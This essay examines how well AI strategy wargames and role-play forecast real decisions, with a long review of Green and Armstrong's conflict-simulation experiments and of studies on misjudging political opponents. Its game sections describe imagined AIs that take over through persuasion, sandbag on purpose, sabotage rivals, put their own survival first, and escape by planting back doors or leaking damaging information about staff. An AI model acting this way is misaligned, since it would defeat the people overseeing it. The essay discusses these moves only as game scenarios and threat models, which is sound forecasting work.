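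In June 2024 the US government ran a four-hour simulation of an AI security incident with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, including staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). They worked on how companies and the government would share information about threats, so the company staff presumably acted much as they would at work. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA didn't disclose what the simulated incident was, so outsiders can't compare the players' responses with what the same companies do in a real one. Officials and company staff who know how their organisations would respond may also have good reasons not to reveal it, even in a game.

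Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour game held in Warsaw in September 2025, which the organisation adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement took roles including governments, AI labs, meat producers, funders and campaigners. The roles matched their expertise as far as possible, but the players knew some much better than others. One player complained that the animal organisations were badly underprepared and had no proper strategy. This may have been an accurate portrayal, if real animal organisations also lack a strategy for advanced AI.

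But tension between the United States and China, not the campaigners' choices, decided the game. It rose towards a world war and pushed animal welfare aside, as it had in the earlier run. So the outcome depended most on roles that leaders of the animal movement are unlikely to know first-hand. Sentient Futures cautions that the game was only as good as the participants' ability to take their characters' perspectives, and that it wasn't meant as a prediction.

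### Who plays China

American institutions have used both people and AI to play Chinese officials. In the simulated Taiwan crisis in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the institute's staff played China against two versions of the US National Security Council, one made up of people and one of language models. In the exercise for *Red Kraken*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, members of two congressional committees played the US government and a specially built AI agent played Beijing. Its makers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may draw on the record more fully than most human players do. But the record contains only the operations that outsiders discovered and traced to China, and it may be a poor guide to how China's leaders would treat an AI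 system unlike any that exists.

In a run called "Optimal China", the AI Futures Project instead decided in advance that China's leaders would be competent and deeply worried about AI, and that they would accept neither a serious risk of human extinction nor American dominance. Because the designers chose these aims, such a run can't show what China wants, only what a China with these aims might achieve.

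In this run China achieved little. It had less computing power than the United States and less influence abroad, and it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading AI company that didn't care about losing control of AI. The AI systems took over. In an earlier run, the US government was the worried and competent party. It led an international pause on AI development, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose Washington by supporting it.

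One explanation for the difference is that only the United States has the leverage to get a pause. But one of the game's designers thought the China player could have pressed harder for a deal from the start. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time. With only one run of each kind, nobody can tell whether the difference came from China's position or from how the player handled it.

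As of October 2026, there seems to be no published account of an AI game in which Chinese participants play China, though Chinese institutions may well run such games in private. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the nearest thing, unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments. In one role-play, a weapon belonging to one country hits another country's plane and kills the pilot, and the first country blames an algorithm. The organisers used invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land so that nobody had to play China or the United States. The participants quickly recognised that real rivals would not believe such a claim from each other. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, calls simulations in such expert exchanges especially valuable.

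The talks also illustrate what an outsider playing China could miss. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part, told DefenseScoop that the two sides misunderstood each other for some time because the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. They understood the difference only when both sides put their definitions in writing. A Western player would probably bring the Western definition to the role, and no one else at a Western table would notice. An American official also recalled that a Chinese counterpart, who may have been joking, asked for a "75% safety level" in a discussion of acceptable error rates. One remembered remark is weak evidence, but it differs sharply from the safety-minded China portrayed in Intelligence Rising.

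### Playing an AI system

Nobody has been a superintelligent AI, so a player in that role can't draw on experience or consult someone who has done the job. The AI Futures Project's exercise chooses the AI's goals at random. When Adler played the AI, his dice roll gave him a system that wasn't evil but would, if forced to choose, put its own survival above what was right for humanity. In the "Optimal China" run, the player drew the AI's goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

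One of the AIs' goals in that run was to follow the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The players took this to mean that the AIs should put principles such as human rights first and obey the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives from whoever runs it, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. The AI was also hungry for power within certain ethical limits. The companies didn't catch this in their safety tests because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway.

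The player has to invent almost everything else. He decides whether the AI hides its goals, whether copies of it work together, whom it tries to influence and whether it helps build its successor. As the game goes on, he also has to make plans for a system much cleverer than he is. Adler admitted that a real superintelligence would probably think of better plans than any of his.

The facilitator can make up for some of this by ruling that a mediocre plan succeeds because a superintelligence would have carried it out brilliantly. But then the result depends on the facilitator's view of what a superintelligence could do. In the "Optimal China" run, the AIs gained power partly by persuading people. Every important person had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited each conflict between humans. No player had to be as persuasive as a superintelligence, because the game gave the AI that ability. One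 participant doubted afterwards that real AI systems would be so persuasive. If they aren't, the takeover in this run is poor evidence of how a real one would happen.

### How the designers' odds become the forecast

Drawing the AI's character at random keeps the AI player from always choosing the same kind and keeps the other players from predicting it. It also means the designers largely decide how often the AI turns out to be dangerous. In one run, the AI started with a wish to follow the spec and a short-sighted habit of gaming its training rewards. A player in that run later called the exercise unrealistic and the mix optimistic, and another designer could have chosen a grimmer one.

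Suppose players turn against humanity in 90% of runs when their AI has misaligned goals, and still do so in 5% when its goals are aligned, perhaps because they misjudge what would be good for people. If the designers' dice give the AI misaligned goals in a share m of runs, the share with a hostile AI is 0.9 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m).

| Rolls of a six-sided die that give misaligned goals | Share of runs with misaligned goals | Share of runs with a hostile AI |
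|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 17% | 19% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 83% | 76% |

The players behave in the same way in all three rows. If the designers' dice give the AI misaligned goals in half the runs, and the AI turns hostile in nearly half, that result mostly reflects the odds the designers chose. Running more sessions only brings the result closer to those odds. The extreme case is *The Treacherous Turn*, in which the players jointly act as a misaligned AI and the game master controls the humans who oppose them (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*). Every session has a misaligned AI by design, so the sessions aren't evidence that every real AI will be misaligned.

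The players contribute the other two numbers, the 90% and the 5%. If the designers published these separately, readers could combine them with their own estimate of how likely misalignment is. Someone who put it at 10% would expect a hostile AI in 13.5% of cases. No public record of the AI Futures Project's runs seems to break the results down this way, and outsiders hear mostly anecdotes about individual runs.

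Even those two numbers would be human guesses about how an AI acts on its goals, and the anecdotes suggest that such guesses vary widely. In one run, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build superintelligent successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In another, an aligned AI declared that it was deliberately underperforming whenever Western governments tried to get more out of it. The other players were horrified and thought it was misaligned, but its player explained afterwards that he had been ensuring a smooth transition. A third AI was willing to sabotage China's progress but wouldn't work on more capable systems until people it trusted ran the American companies.

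All three held back work on more capable AI, one out of self-interest and another for humanity's benefit, so an observer couldn't have inferred their goals from their behaviour. A different player given the same goals might have raced ahead, for example because he feared a rival company's AI would do so anyway. The games reveal possibilities that a designer might not have considered, but they don't show which one a real AI system would choose.

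### Complaints about realism, and the designers' replies

Players and readers have criticised the number of AIs in the exercise. Someone who read about the "Optimal China" run argued that AIs will get most of their goals from their users' instructions, so the world will contain thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, not a handful. The organisers replied that they had tried to represent this, although they couldn't list millions of goals. In their game, the five largest groups of AIs held around 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the organisers thought it reasonable to treat the rest as minor players.

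The reply makes sense if computing power becomes that concentrated and the copies inside each group act as one, both of which the organisers assumed. One organiser said that the AIs in a company's data centres would all have essentially the same system prompt and would work smoothly together. If a company's AIs instead competed or misunderstood one another, having one person speak for all of them would make the group look far more united than it was.

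Other complaints concern the facilitator. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a post by a game designer, describes a test of *The Endgame*, in which about 40 people played governments, AI companies, investors, the public and an AI over three rounds. The game set no limits on resources, so a team could do whatever the game master allowed. The playtesters weren't sure whether the three people playing "The AI" represented a superintelligence or human criminals using hacked AI models. Someone who had played both this game and the AI Futures Project's much longer one commented that in each he wished he could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies. Instead, the game master had to make rulings quickly.

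The designer proposed giving teams limited resources and having the AI players start as spectators who gain abilities as the companies build better models. These rules would make the AI's abilities clearer and the rulings more consistent, but they would also fix in advance how quickly an AI becomes powerful, which is something people might hope to learn from the game. A commenter on the post suggested letting a large online audience play the AI together, so that it could do much more than any single player. A crowd would probably find more strategies, and faster. But its members would still be people, many of them playing for fun, and they might choose popular plans over ones that suit the AI's goals.

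The most serious objection is that players may miss strategies a real AI would use. In the AI 2027 forecast, researchers discover that a misaligned system called Agent-4 has been working against them, and in one version of the story the company then restricts it. A reader asked why such a capable system would wait for this to happen when it could have planted a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of itself, or leaked damaging information about the employees who wanted to slow down. The forecasters considered this the best objection they had received so far. They replied that some of these moves might be too risky for the AI, but conceded that none had occurred in their games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Since one reader could think of three plausible strategies that no player had tried, a strategy's absence from these games is very weak evidence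 that a real AI wouldn't use it.

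## Experiments that compared role-play with real decisions

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong compared role-play with real decisions in past disputes, including strikes, a takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a river. They gave students the facts of each dispute but not the outcome, and had them act it out. The students arrived at the real decision about twice as often as people who only tried to predict it. Nobody can yet compare most of the choices in AI games with what governments and companies decided.

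### A nurses' strike, acted out 22 times

In one of the disputes, nurses went on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency appointed a mediator, and the two sides reached an agreement. For his 2002 study, Green wrote an account of the dispute that left out the agreement. Members of the nurses' real negotiating team later acted out the dispute from his material, and the principal negotiator considered the material fair and accurate.

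Green recruited 110 people, mostly students, and divided them into 22 groups of five, each with two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. He gave every player a description of their role, told them to adopt it until the exercise was over, and then had them read about the dispute. Reading the role first can affect the result. Armstrong cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which pairs who read their roles before the facts of a law case reached different outcomes from pairs who read the facts first.

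The players put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. The two sides arranged their own meetings and could talk privately in between. Players could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts. A group that hadn't settled after 30 minutes had to accept the mediator's help, a rule that Green added to imitate a new employment law. Most groups needed between 45 minutes and an hour. Each player then recorded the group's decision by choosing from a fixed list. If time had run out, they chose the decision they thought the group would have reached.

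The real agreement was a compromise between the two sides, and the players reached it in 18 of the 22 groups, or 82%. A random pick from the list would have been right a third of the time.

For comparison, Green gave the role descriptions, the account and the list to people who made predictions without role-playing. Some were novices using unaided judgement. The others were game theorists, who use mathematics to study how rational parties act when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. To recruit the game theorists, he emailed 558 addresses, mostly of Game Theory Society members, and 21 people sent back forecasts for at least one conflict.

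### Results for eight conflicts

The 2002 study covered six conflicts, four of which Armstrong and his colleagues had already used in role-plays. Two published commentaries on the study, by Erev and colleagues and by Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might predict some kinds of conflict better than others. So for his 2005 paper, Green added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. He dropped one of the original six, a drug company's decision, because only one side had taken part in the role-play. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision in the remaining eight conflicts.

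| Conflict | Random pick | Novices predicting | Game theorists predicting | Simulated interaction (sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 (14) |
| American football players demand 55% of their clubs' revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 (10) |
| An appliance maker asks a supermarket chain to join a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 (12) |
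| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 (10) |
| Steel company managers argue over buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 (17) |
| An employee disputes the pay grade of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 (10) |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 (105) |

The averages give each conflict equal weight and are based on 354 forecasts by novices, 101 by game theorists and 105 by role-playing groups. The working-paper version, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), gives 357 forecasts by novices, 32% of them correct, and 102 by game theorists.

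On these averages, game theorists were wrong 69% of the time and role-players 38% of the time, so role-play reduced error by about 45% ((69 − 38) ÷ 69). The paper reports 47% because Green calculated the reduction for each of the eight conflicts and then averaged the results. This method gives more weight to conflicts that the game theorists predicted well. In the Euphrates dispute, for example, error fell 15 percentage points, from 25% to 10%, which is a 60% reduction. In the museum dispute it fell 23 points, from 94% to 71%, but that is only a 24% reduction.

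In 1961 Philco, an American appliance maker, proposed a scheme to a supermarket chain to help sell its products. Customers would get 5% of what they had spent on groceries taken off their monthly payments on an appliance, and Philco and the chain would share the cost. The chain could accept the plan, accept a limited version or refuse. Most of the game theorists predicted a short trial, but the chain accepted the full plan, as it did in three-quarters of the role-plays.

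A single session still produced the wrong decision more than a third of the time. But when Green took the most common decision across the sessions for each conflict, it matched the real decision in seven of eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common answer matched in three of eight.

The scores are weak evidence of which kinds of actor people portray well. The three employment disputes average 67% and the three commercial ones 58%, a small gap for so few cases. A government was a party in only two of the conflicts, and those have the highest and lowest scores in the table. In the lowest-scoring one, the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands, and 13 of the 14 role-plays ended in that decision or a similar one, so the score would be higher if similar decisions counted. The scores are also for joint decisions, so they can't show which side the students portrayed better.

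### Why acting out a dispute beat thinking about it

People often advise negotiators to stand in the other side's shoes. In a 2011 paper, Green and Armstrong tested this advice, which they call role thinking, on nine conflicts. The novices, 103 second-year university students, made 107 forecasts, of which 33% were correct. The experts, 27 postgraduates at a naval school, made 101 forecasts, of which 31% were correct. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, their decisions were correct 60% of the time.

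People who think about every role get much of the same information as people who play one, but they don't bargain, so the contrast suggests that interaction produces the gain in accuracy. An earlier test by Armstrong supports this. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for the supermarket and museum conflicts and asked them to discuss each situation from the decision-makers' perspective before predicting the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the role descriptions.

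Armstrong also had the same participants predict the outcome of one conflict and act out another, and he assigned the conflicts at random. So the role-players can't have done better just because they were brighter or more interested than the people making predictions.

An experiment with mock juries, by Kerr and colleagues, illustrates how interaction can change a forecast. Before deliberating, about half of the 117 mock jurors thought the defendant was guilty. None of their juries convicted, although a forecast based on those opinions would have been that about half would. Among other juries, which believed that their verdict would count, only one in 12 convicted. Someone who imagines a role alone has little to go on except the opinions people hold before they interact, and in this experiment those were a poor guide to the verdicts.

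The drug company's decision complicates the explanation, because role-play predicted it without an opponent. Medical scientists had recommended that Upjohn take its drug Panalba off the market. Between the 1970s and 1988, Armstrong and others had groups of seven play Upjohn's board in 12 countries, with nobody playing the regulator. None of the 83 groups agreed to withdraw the drug, and 76% decided to keep selling it and fight a ban by legal and political means, as Upjohn did. Armstrong also asked 64 people, mostly economists, to predict the decision, and only 34% of them expected this.

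Brief and colleagues asked 44 people to play a board member who couldn't attend a meeting and sent in a vote instead, and 39% voted to remove the drug. When people played the board together, no board removed it. Discussion with colleagues on the same side can apparently matter as much as bargaining with an opponent. If so, an AI game in which one person plays the whole Chinese government, as in the online session of Intelligence Rising, loses part of what made these role-plays accurate.

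The experiments don't completely isolate the effect of interaction. Someone playing a union negotiator has one set of interests to defend, whereas someone making a prediction has to consider everyone's. Role-players also spent longer on the task, taking up to an hour in the steel company conflict, compared with an average of 15 minutes for novices making predictions. The extra time probably isn't the main reason role-players did better, though, because game theorists who spent longer on their forecasts were no more accurate than those who were quick.

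### What people expected of experts

Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences how accurate they thought each method would be. The 77 people whose answers they used included academics, business school alumni, police educators and professionals in conflict management. Their median guesses were 30% for novices using unaided judgement, 40% for novices role-playing in simulated interactions and 50% for game theorists. They were right about unaided novices, but overrated the game theorists by 19 points and underrated the role-playing students by 22. The audiences' real expectations may have been a little lower, since Green discarded any guess below the 28% expected from chance.

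Experts in general did no better than the game theorists. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts, all made by unaided judgement. The experts were little better than the novices, and neither group was much better than chance. Experts with more experience were no more accurate. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, based on only 27 forecasts, and the other game theorists were right 29% of the time.

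Taking part in a dispute doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Armstrong and his fellow editors of a new journal were negotiating with its publisher for higher royalties. He was confident that the two sides would agree, but they didn't. When he later had students act out the negotiation, 42% of the sessions ended without agreement, while only 12% of the people he asked to predict the outcome expected this. Most of the role-plays were wrong too, but they would have shown him that failure was a serious possibility.

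These findings all concern experts who make predictions. There is little evidence on whether experts make better players. In the nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of professional mediators, managers and union negotiators. Neither had settled after an hour and a half, but both named the real agreement as the likely outcome. In some of the steel company sessions, Green gave the role of chairman to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people with quantitative skills. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups whose roles he had assigned at random. Armstrong cites a review of political role-playing by Mandel, who concluded that experts and novices produced similar results.

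Armstrong advises casting people similar to the real decision-makers if that is cheap, and otherwise people who are somewhat similar. That seems reasonable for the conflicts he studied, because most students have some idea of what an employee wants from a pay review or why a shop might turn down a supplier. They know much less about how the Chinese leadership weighs a technical advantage against the risk of war, so the evidence that casting hardly matters may not apply to that role.

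### Objections to the experiments

Green or Armstrong selected every conflict, and both favour role-play. Armstrong warned in 2001 that researchers tend to pick cases whose outcome would surprise experts, which makes prediction look worse than it usually is. If this bias explained the results, role-play should have had a smaller advantage in easily predicted conflicts. Armstrong (2002) tested this in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary on Green's first study, and found that role-play removed about half the error of unaided judgement in both the easier and the harder conflicts. In his 2005 comparison with game theorists, Green found similar reductions of 49% and 45%.

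These checks compare only conflicts within the sample, so they can't show how accurately role-play would forecast ordinary disputes that neither researcher thought worth writing up. Armstrong invited game theorists to suggest conflicts, but by 2002 none had done so.

A forecast made in advance is less open to this objection, because nobody can select a dispute for a surprising outcome that isn't yet known. The football dispute is the only one in the table that was forecast in advance. Armstrong based his description on press reports from 1 February 1982, before negotiations had started. His role-plays pointed to a strike, and the Philadelphia Inquirer published his forecast on 8 July. The football players went on strike that season.

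Some participants might also have recognised the conflicts despite the disguises. Green asked participants whether they recognised a conflict and excluded anyone who correctly identified it. One game theorist recognised the museum dispute. A student recognised the steel company but didn't remember what it had decided, and she didn't discuss it with her group. In the nurses' dispute, Green used the real names until someone objected to playing a real person. Some people may have half-remembered a story without saying so. But this would have helped the people making predictions as well as the players, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

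The person describing a conflict often knew how it had ended and might have stressed the facts that led there. Everyone again received the same facts, but this slant would make 62% too high as an estimate of how well role-play predicts decisions that nobody knows yet.

Giving participants a list of options made the task easier, and the scores depend on how the researchers divided those options. In the football dispute, 88% of the game theorists foresaw a strike, but only the 29% who chose a long strike counted as correct, because the list separated long, medium and short strikes. In the dispute about the employee's pay grade, two or perhaps three of the four options were at least partly right.

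Green dealt with this by asking five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6 and the game theorists 4.3, while random choices would have averaged 4.1. The raters agreed only modestly, but role-play was ahead in every conflict, so its lead doesn't depend on the strict scoring. The ratings can't show whether the players would have thought of the real decision without a list. All but two of the lists date from after the dispute ended. Even so, most raters thought no option fully matched the real decision in the nurses', pay-grade and Euphrates disputes, so for these Green counted the highest-rated option as correct.

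The averages are limited evidence because they come from only eight conflicts. Sessions on the same conflict share its description and outcome, so the 105 sessions aren't independent tests. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead. Role-play's accuracy is much less certain. Its average was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 79% if the eight conflicts are treated as a random sample of disputes, although they weren't one. Treating every session as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 53% to 71%.

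The 60% from the study of role thinking probably comes from these same conflicts, so it is not separate confirmation either. That study covered nine conflicts, and the eight in the table plus Armstrong's journal negotiation, at 42%, also average 60%.

Several commentators questioned whether Green had tested game theory at all. Five economics students rated how far the game theorists' explanations of their forecasts showed them applying the theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green accepts that he tested how game theorists handle a practical problem, not formal models. Bolton went further and argued that people need game theory to design a role-play in the first place, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post summarising the debate. Choosing which parties and options to include is something like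 setting up a mathematical game, but the descriptions in these experiments are plain accounts of a dispute that someone could write without knowing the theory. These objections don't affect the comparison between role-play and unaided judgement, which is the usual alternative for anyone wondering what the Chinese government will do.

Armstrong's decision to leave out the Panalba case is also disputed. It was the only conflict in which the game theorists did better than the role-players, with 84% against 76%, and excluding it lowers the game theorists' average in the 2002 study from 37% to 28%. Role-play leads by a wide margin with or without the case. The exclusion looks convenient for Armstrong, who favours role-play, but he had already said that the method suits conflicts in which the parties interact.

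Armstrong was not a neutral judge. He had supplied most of the earlier data, and he wrote in his commentary that, with the journal editor's permission, he had promised Green publication in advance if Green responded reasonably to reviewers. He did this because he expected reviewers to reject findings that challenged their beliefs. In a piece for managers in Knowledge at Wharton, he wrote that in a career going back to 1960 he had never seen another forecasting method bring such large improvements. Enthusiasm can affect how a researcher briefs players or writes a description, even without any intention to mislead. These concerns do not make the results wrong, and Green published his materials so that others could check them.

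Green (2002), replying to commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict*, argued that their concerns didn't threaten his conclusions and said it would be valuable for advocates of game theory to repeat the research. A later experiment, *Wisdom of group forecasts* (2012), examined role-playing in groups that had to agree on sales forecasts, which is a different task from predicting how opponents will settle a conflict. All the scores in the table come from Green, Armstrong and people who worked with them, so one replication by sceptics would be more useful than tests of several new conflicts by the same researchers.

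### How AI cases differ

The students who acted out the Euphrates dispute didn't know they were playing Iraq and Syria, because Green had changed the names and called one of the countries Midistan. They therefore couldn't draw on their beliefs about Syria's leaders. They knew only the situation, in which two dry countries needed the same river and a third had called them to talks. Nine of the ten sessions still ended as the real dispute did, with the upstream country releasing more water.

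This result is encouraging for AI games in one respect, because it suggests that a situation can constrain governments so much that players needn't know them well. But it doesn't test how well players portray a government they can identify, which is the skill AI games depend on. Someone playing China in an AI game knows it is China and draws on what they have read about it. Green's experiments can't show whether this makes the portrayal better or worse. A designer could run half of the sessions with invented countries and compare the results, although most players would quickly guess which two powers were racing to build advanced AI.

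Green's players also started from facts, since all of the conflicts had really happened and people who were present had checked some of his descriptions. The players' 62% score therefore doesn't show how well they would forecast in an AI game whose scenario turns out to be wrong.

The number of parties also matters. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of office would nominate for US president, with participants representing states, interest groups and politicians. By 1984, they had picked the right candidate 13 times out of 18. In the 12 races that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times. Armstrong concludes that role-play offered no advantage over a survey here. For a game with two governments, several companies and an AI system, these conventions are a more relevant comparison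 than two pairs of people bargaining over a contract. But there are no polls for what an AI company will do in 2029, so a game might still be the best method available.

In several of Green's conflicts, the real parties met and settled the matter face to face, much as the students did, but decisions about AI take shape over months inside ministries and companies, among people who may never meet the other side. The experiments also provide no evidence about how well a person can play an AI system, because every role in them was human.

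Researchers could test role-play on AI cases under conditions closer to those in which it has worked. They could choose a current dispute between two parties, such as a government and an AI company negotiating over access to a new model before its release. They would describe the dispute on one page, list the possible decisions, run ten sessions with several players on each side, and publish the result before the parties decide, as Armstrong did with the football strike. Each forecast would cover only a small part of what an AI strategy game is meant to explore, but researchers could check within months whether it was right.

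## Experiments on portraying political opponents and foreign actors

Unlike Green's students in the Euphrates dispute, players in an AI game know whom they are playing, and they act on their beliefs about that actor. Researchers have measured such beliefs closely in American politics, where they can ask real liberals and conservatives what they think and compare their answers with other people's guesses. Most people know how the two sides differ but greatly overestimate the difference.

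### Answering as a typical liberal or conservative

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, gave a questionnaire about morality to 2,212 American visitors to a psychology research website, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. In one half of the questionnaire, participants rated how relevant certain considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, and in the other half they rated how much they agreed with moral statements. The questions covered concern about harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Participants answered some versions as themselves and others as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would.

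When answering for themselves, liberals cared more about harm and fairness, and conservatives cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Participants predicted the direction of all these differences correctly but overestimated their size. On a six-point scale, the typical liberal and typical conservative they portrayed differed by 1.41 points on average, while real liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57. Even people who placed themselves at the two extremes of the political scale differed by only 0.98.

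The table shows the gaps for the half of the questionnaire about relevance.

| Concern | Real gap between liberals and conservatives | Gap predicted by liberals | Gap predicted by moderates | Gap predicted by conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.57 | 1.78 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
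| Purity | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.53 |

Liberals were the least accurate overall. Their largest error was underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. Conservatives were the most accurate about these two concerns, and moderates were the most accurate about the other three.

Conservatives predicted the gap between the two sides' concern about harm almost perfectly, but only because they underestimated both sides' concern by similar amounts. Players in a game could likewise show correctly how much the US and Chinese governments differ while portraying both badly.

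People also misjudged their own side. Liberals underestimated how much other liberals care about loyalty, authority and purity, and their error was larger than conservatives' error about liberals. Graham and colleagues suspect this is because people can easily imagine members of their own group who are more extreme than they are.

The participants weren't a representative sample, and the conservatives among them may have known more liberals than most conservatives do, which could explain some of their advantage. The sample is less likely to explain the exaggeration, which also appeared when Graham and colleagues compared the predictions with answers from a national survey of 1,001 people.

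### Misjudging who supports each party

People make similar errors about plain facts. For *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belongs to groups associated with that party.

| Group | Average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Democrats in a trade union | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
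| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39.1% | 21.3% |

Ahler and Sood attribute the errors to how people picture a party. A trait comes to mind because it distinguishes one party's supporters from the other's, even if few of them have it. For example, rich people may be more likely than others to be Republicans, but very few Republicans are rich.

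Supporters of a party were somewhat better informed about it than their opponents were. Democrats overestimated the Democratic groups by an average of 214%, and Republicans overestimated them by 306%. For the Republican groups, the figures were 381% for Republicans and 515% for Democrats. So insiders had an advantage, but a player who relied on an insider's estimates would still be badly wrong. (The percentages are so large partly because the true shares are small. An estimate of 38% for a group that makes up 2% is an error of more than 1,600%.)

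For seven of the eight groups, people who followed political news most closely gave the most exaggerated estimates. The exception was high earners, whose share of the population the media had often reported. AI games tend to attract people who follow politics, so their players may have absorbed more stereotypes of each party than other people. The link between following political news and exaggerating is only a correlation, though, and the survey didn't test whether the same people would predict a president's decisions badly.

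Part of the error may come from a general tendency to overestimate the size of small groups, whether or not they are parties. Researchers disagree about what causes this tendency. One explanation is that people who are unsure simply shift their answers towards what they expect of groups in general. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that rare groups also stand out in perception and memory. However, Ahler and Sood's experiments suggest that their participants' errors were specific to the parties and didn't come from trouble with numbers.

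### Writing as an opponent

Surveys like these have two weaknesses, according to Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. Participants may give an insulting answer to show their dislike of the other side, and researchers tend to choose questions they expect people to get wrong. Someone who wanted to show that the parties understand each other could choose different questions.

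The ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass as a political opponent, avoids some of this by letting people write in their own words. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass as a human. *The Ideological Turing Test*, a post, quotes the proposal by Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

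In 1972 Dawes and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which hawks and doves wrote statements and each side then said which ones went too far. According to Econlib, an economics website, hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 by fellow hawks, while doves rejected 9 of the 40 by hawks and 8 of the 40 by fellow doves. So the doves exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while the hawks hardly exaggerated. The doves' error amounts to five extra rejected statements, but it is in the same direction as the liberals' error in the questionnaire.

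More recent writers have done better. In a 2019 study reported in Experimental History, 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party. They were randomly assigned to write about their own party or pretend to support the other, and they earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned more for correctly identifying more of them as real or fake.

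Democratic and Republican readers did no better than chance at picking out the writers who were only pretending to belong to their party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. Having friends and family in the other party made little or no difference to how well a writer pretended.

However, a statistical model classified about 70% of the real and false statements correctly, so the imitations differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed. If Republicans can't recognise a written imitation of a Republican, their approval of how a player portrays a Republican president is weak evidence that the portrayal is accurate.

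The test was also easy. One reader of the article objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that a proper Turing test needs questions. Caplan's version would give a pretender an hour to slip up. A role-play game is closer to Caplan's version, because other players make offers and threats that nobody could prepare for. But those players are trying to get something from the person playing the president, and have little reason to test whether the portrayal is convincing.

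Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tested shorter texts on British disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. They asked 600 people to each give three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the arguments, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if real supporters of the position agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with arguments from their own side.

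| Writer | Imitations that passed | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of real arguments for the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan writing as non-vegan | 71% | 4.46 | 4.49 |
| Non-vegan writing as vegan | 71% | 5.81 | 6.00 |
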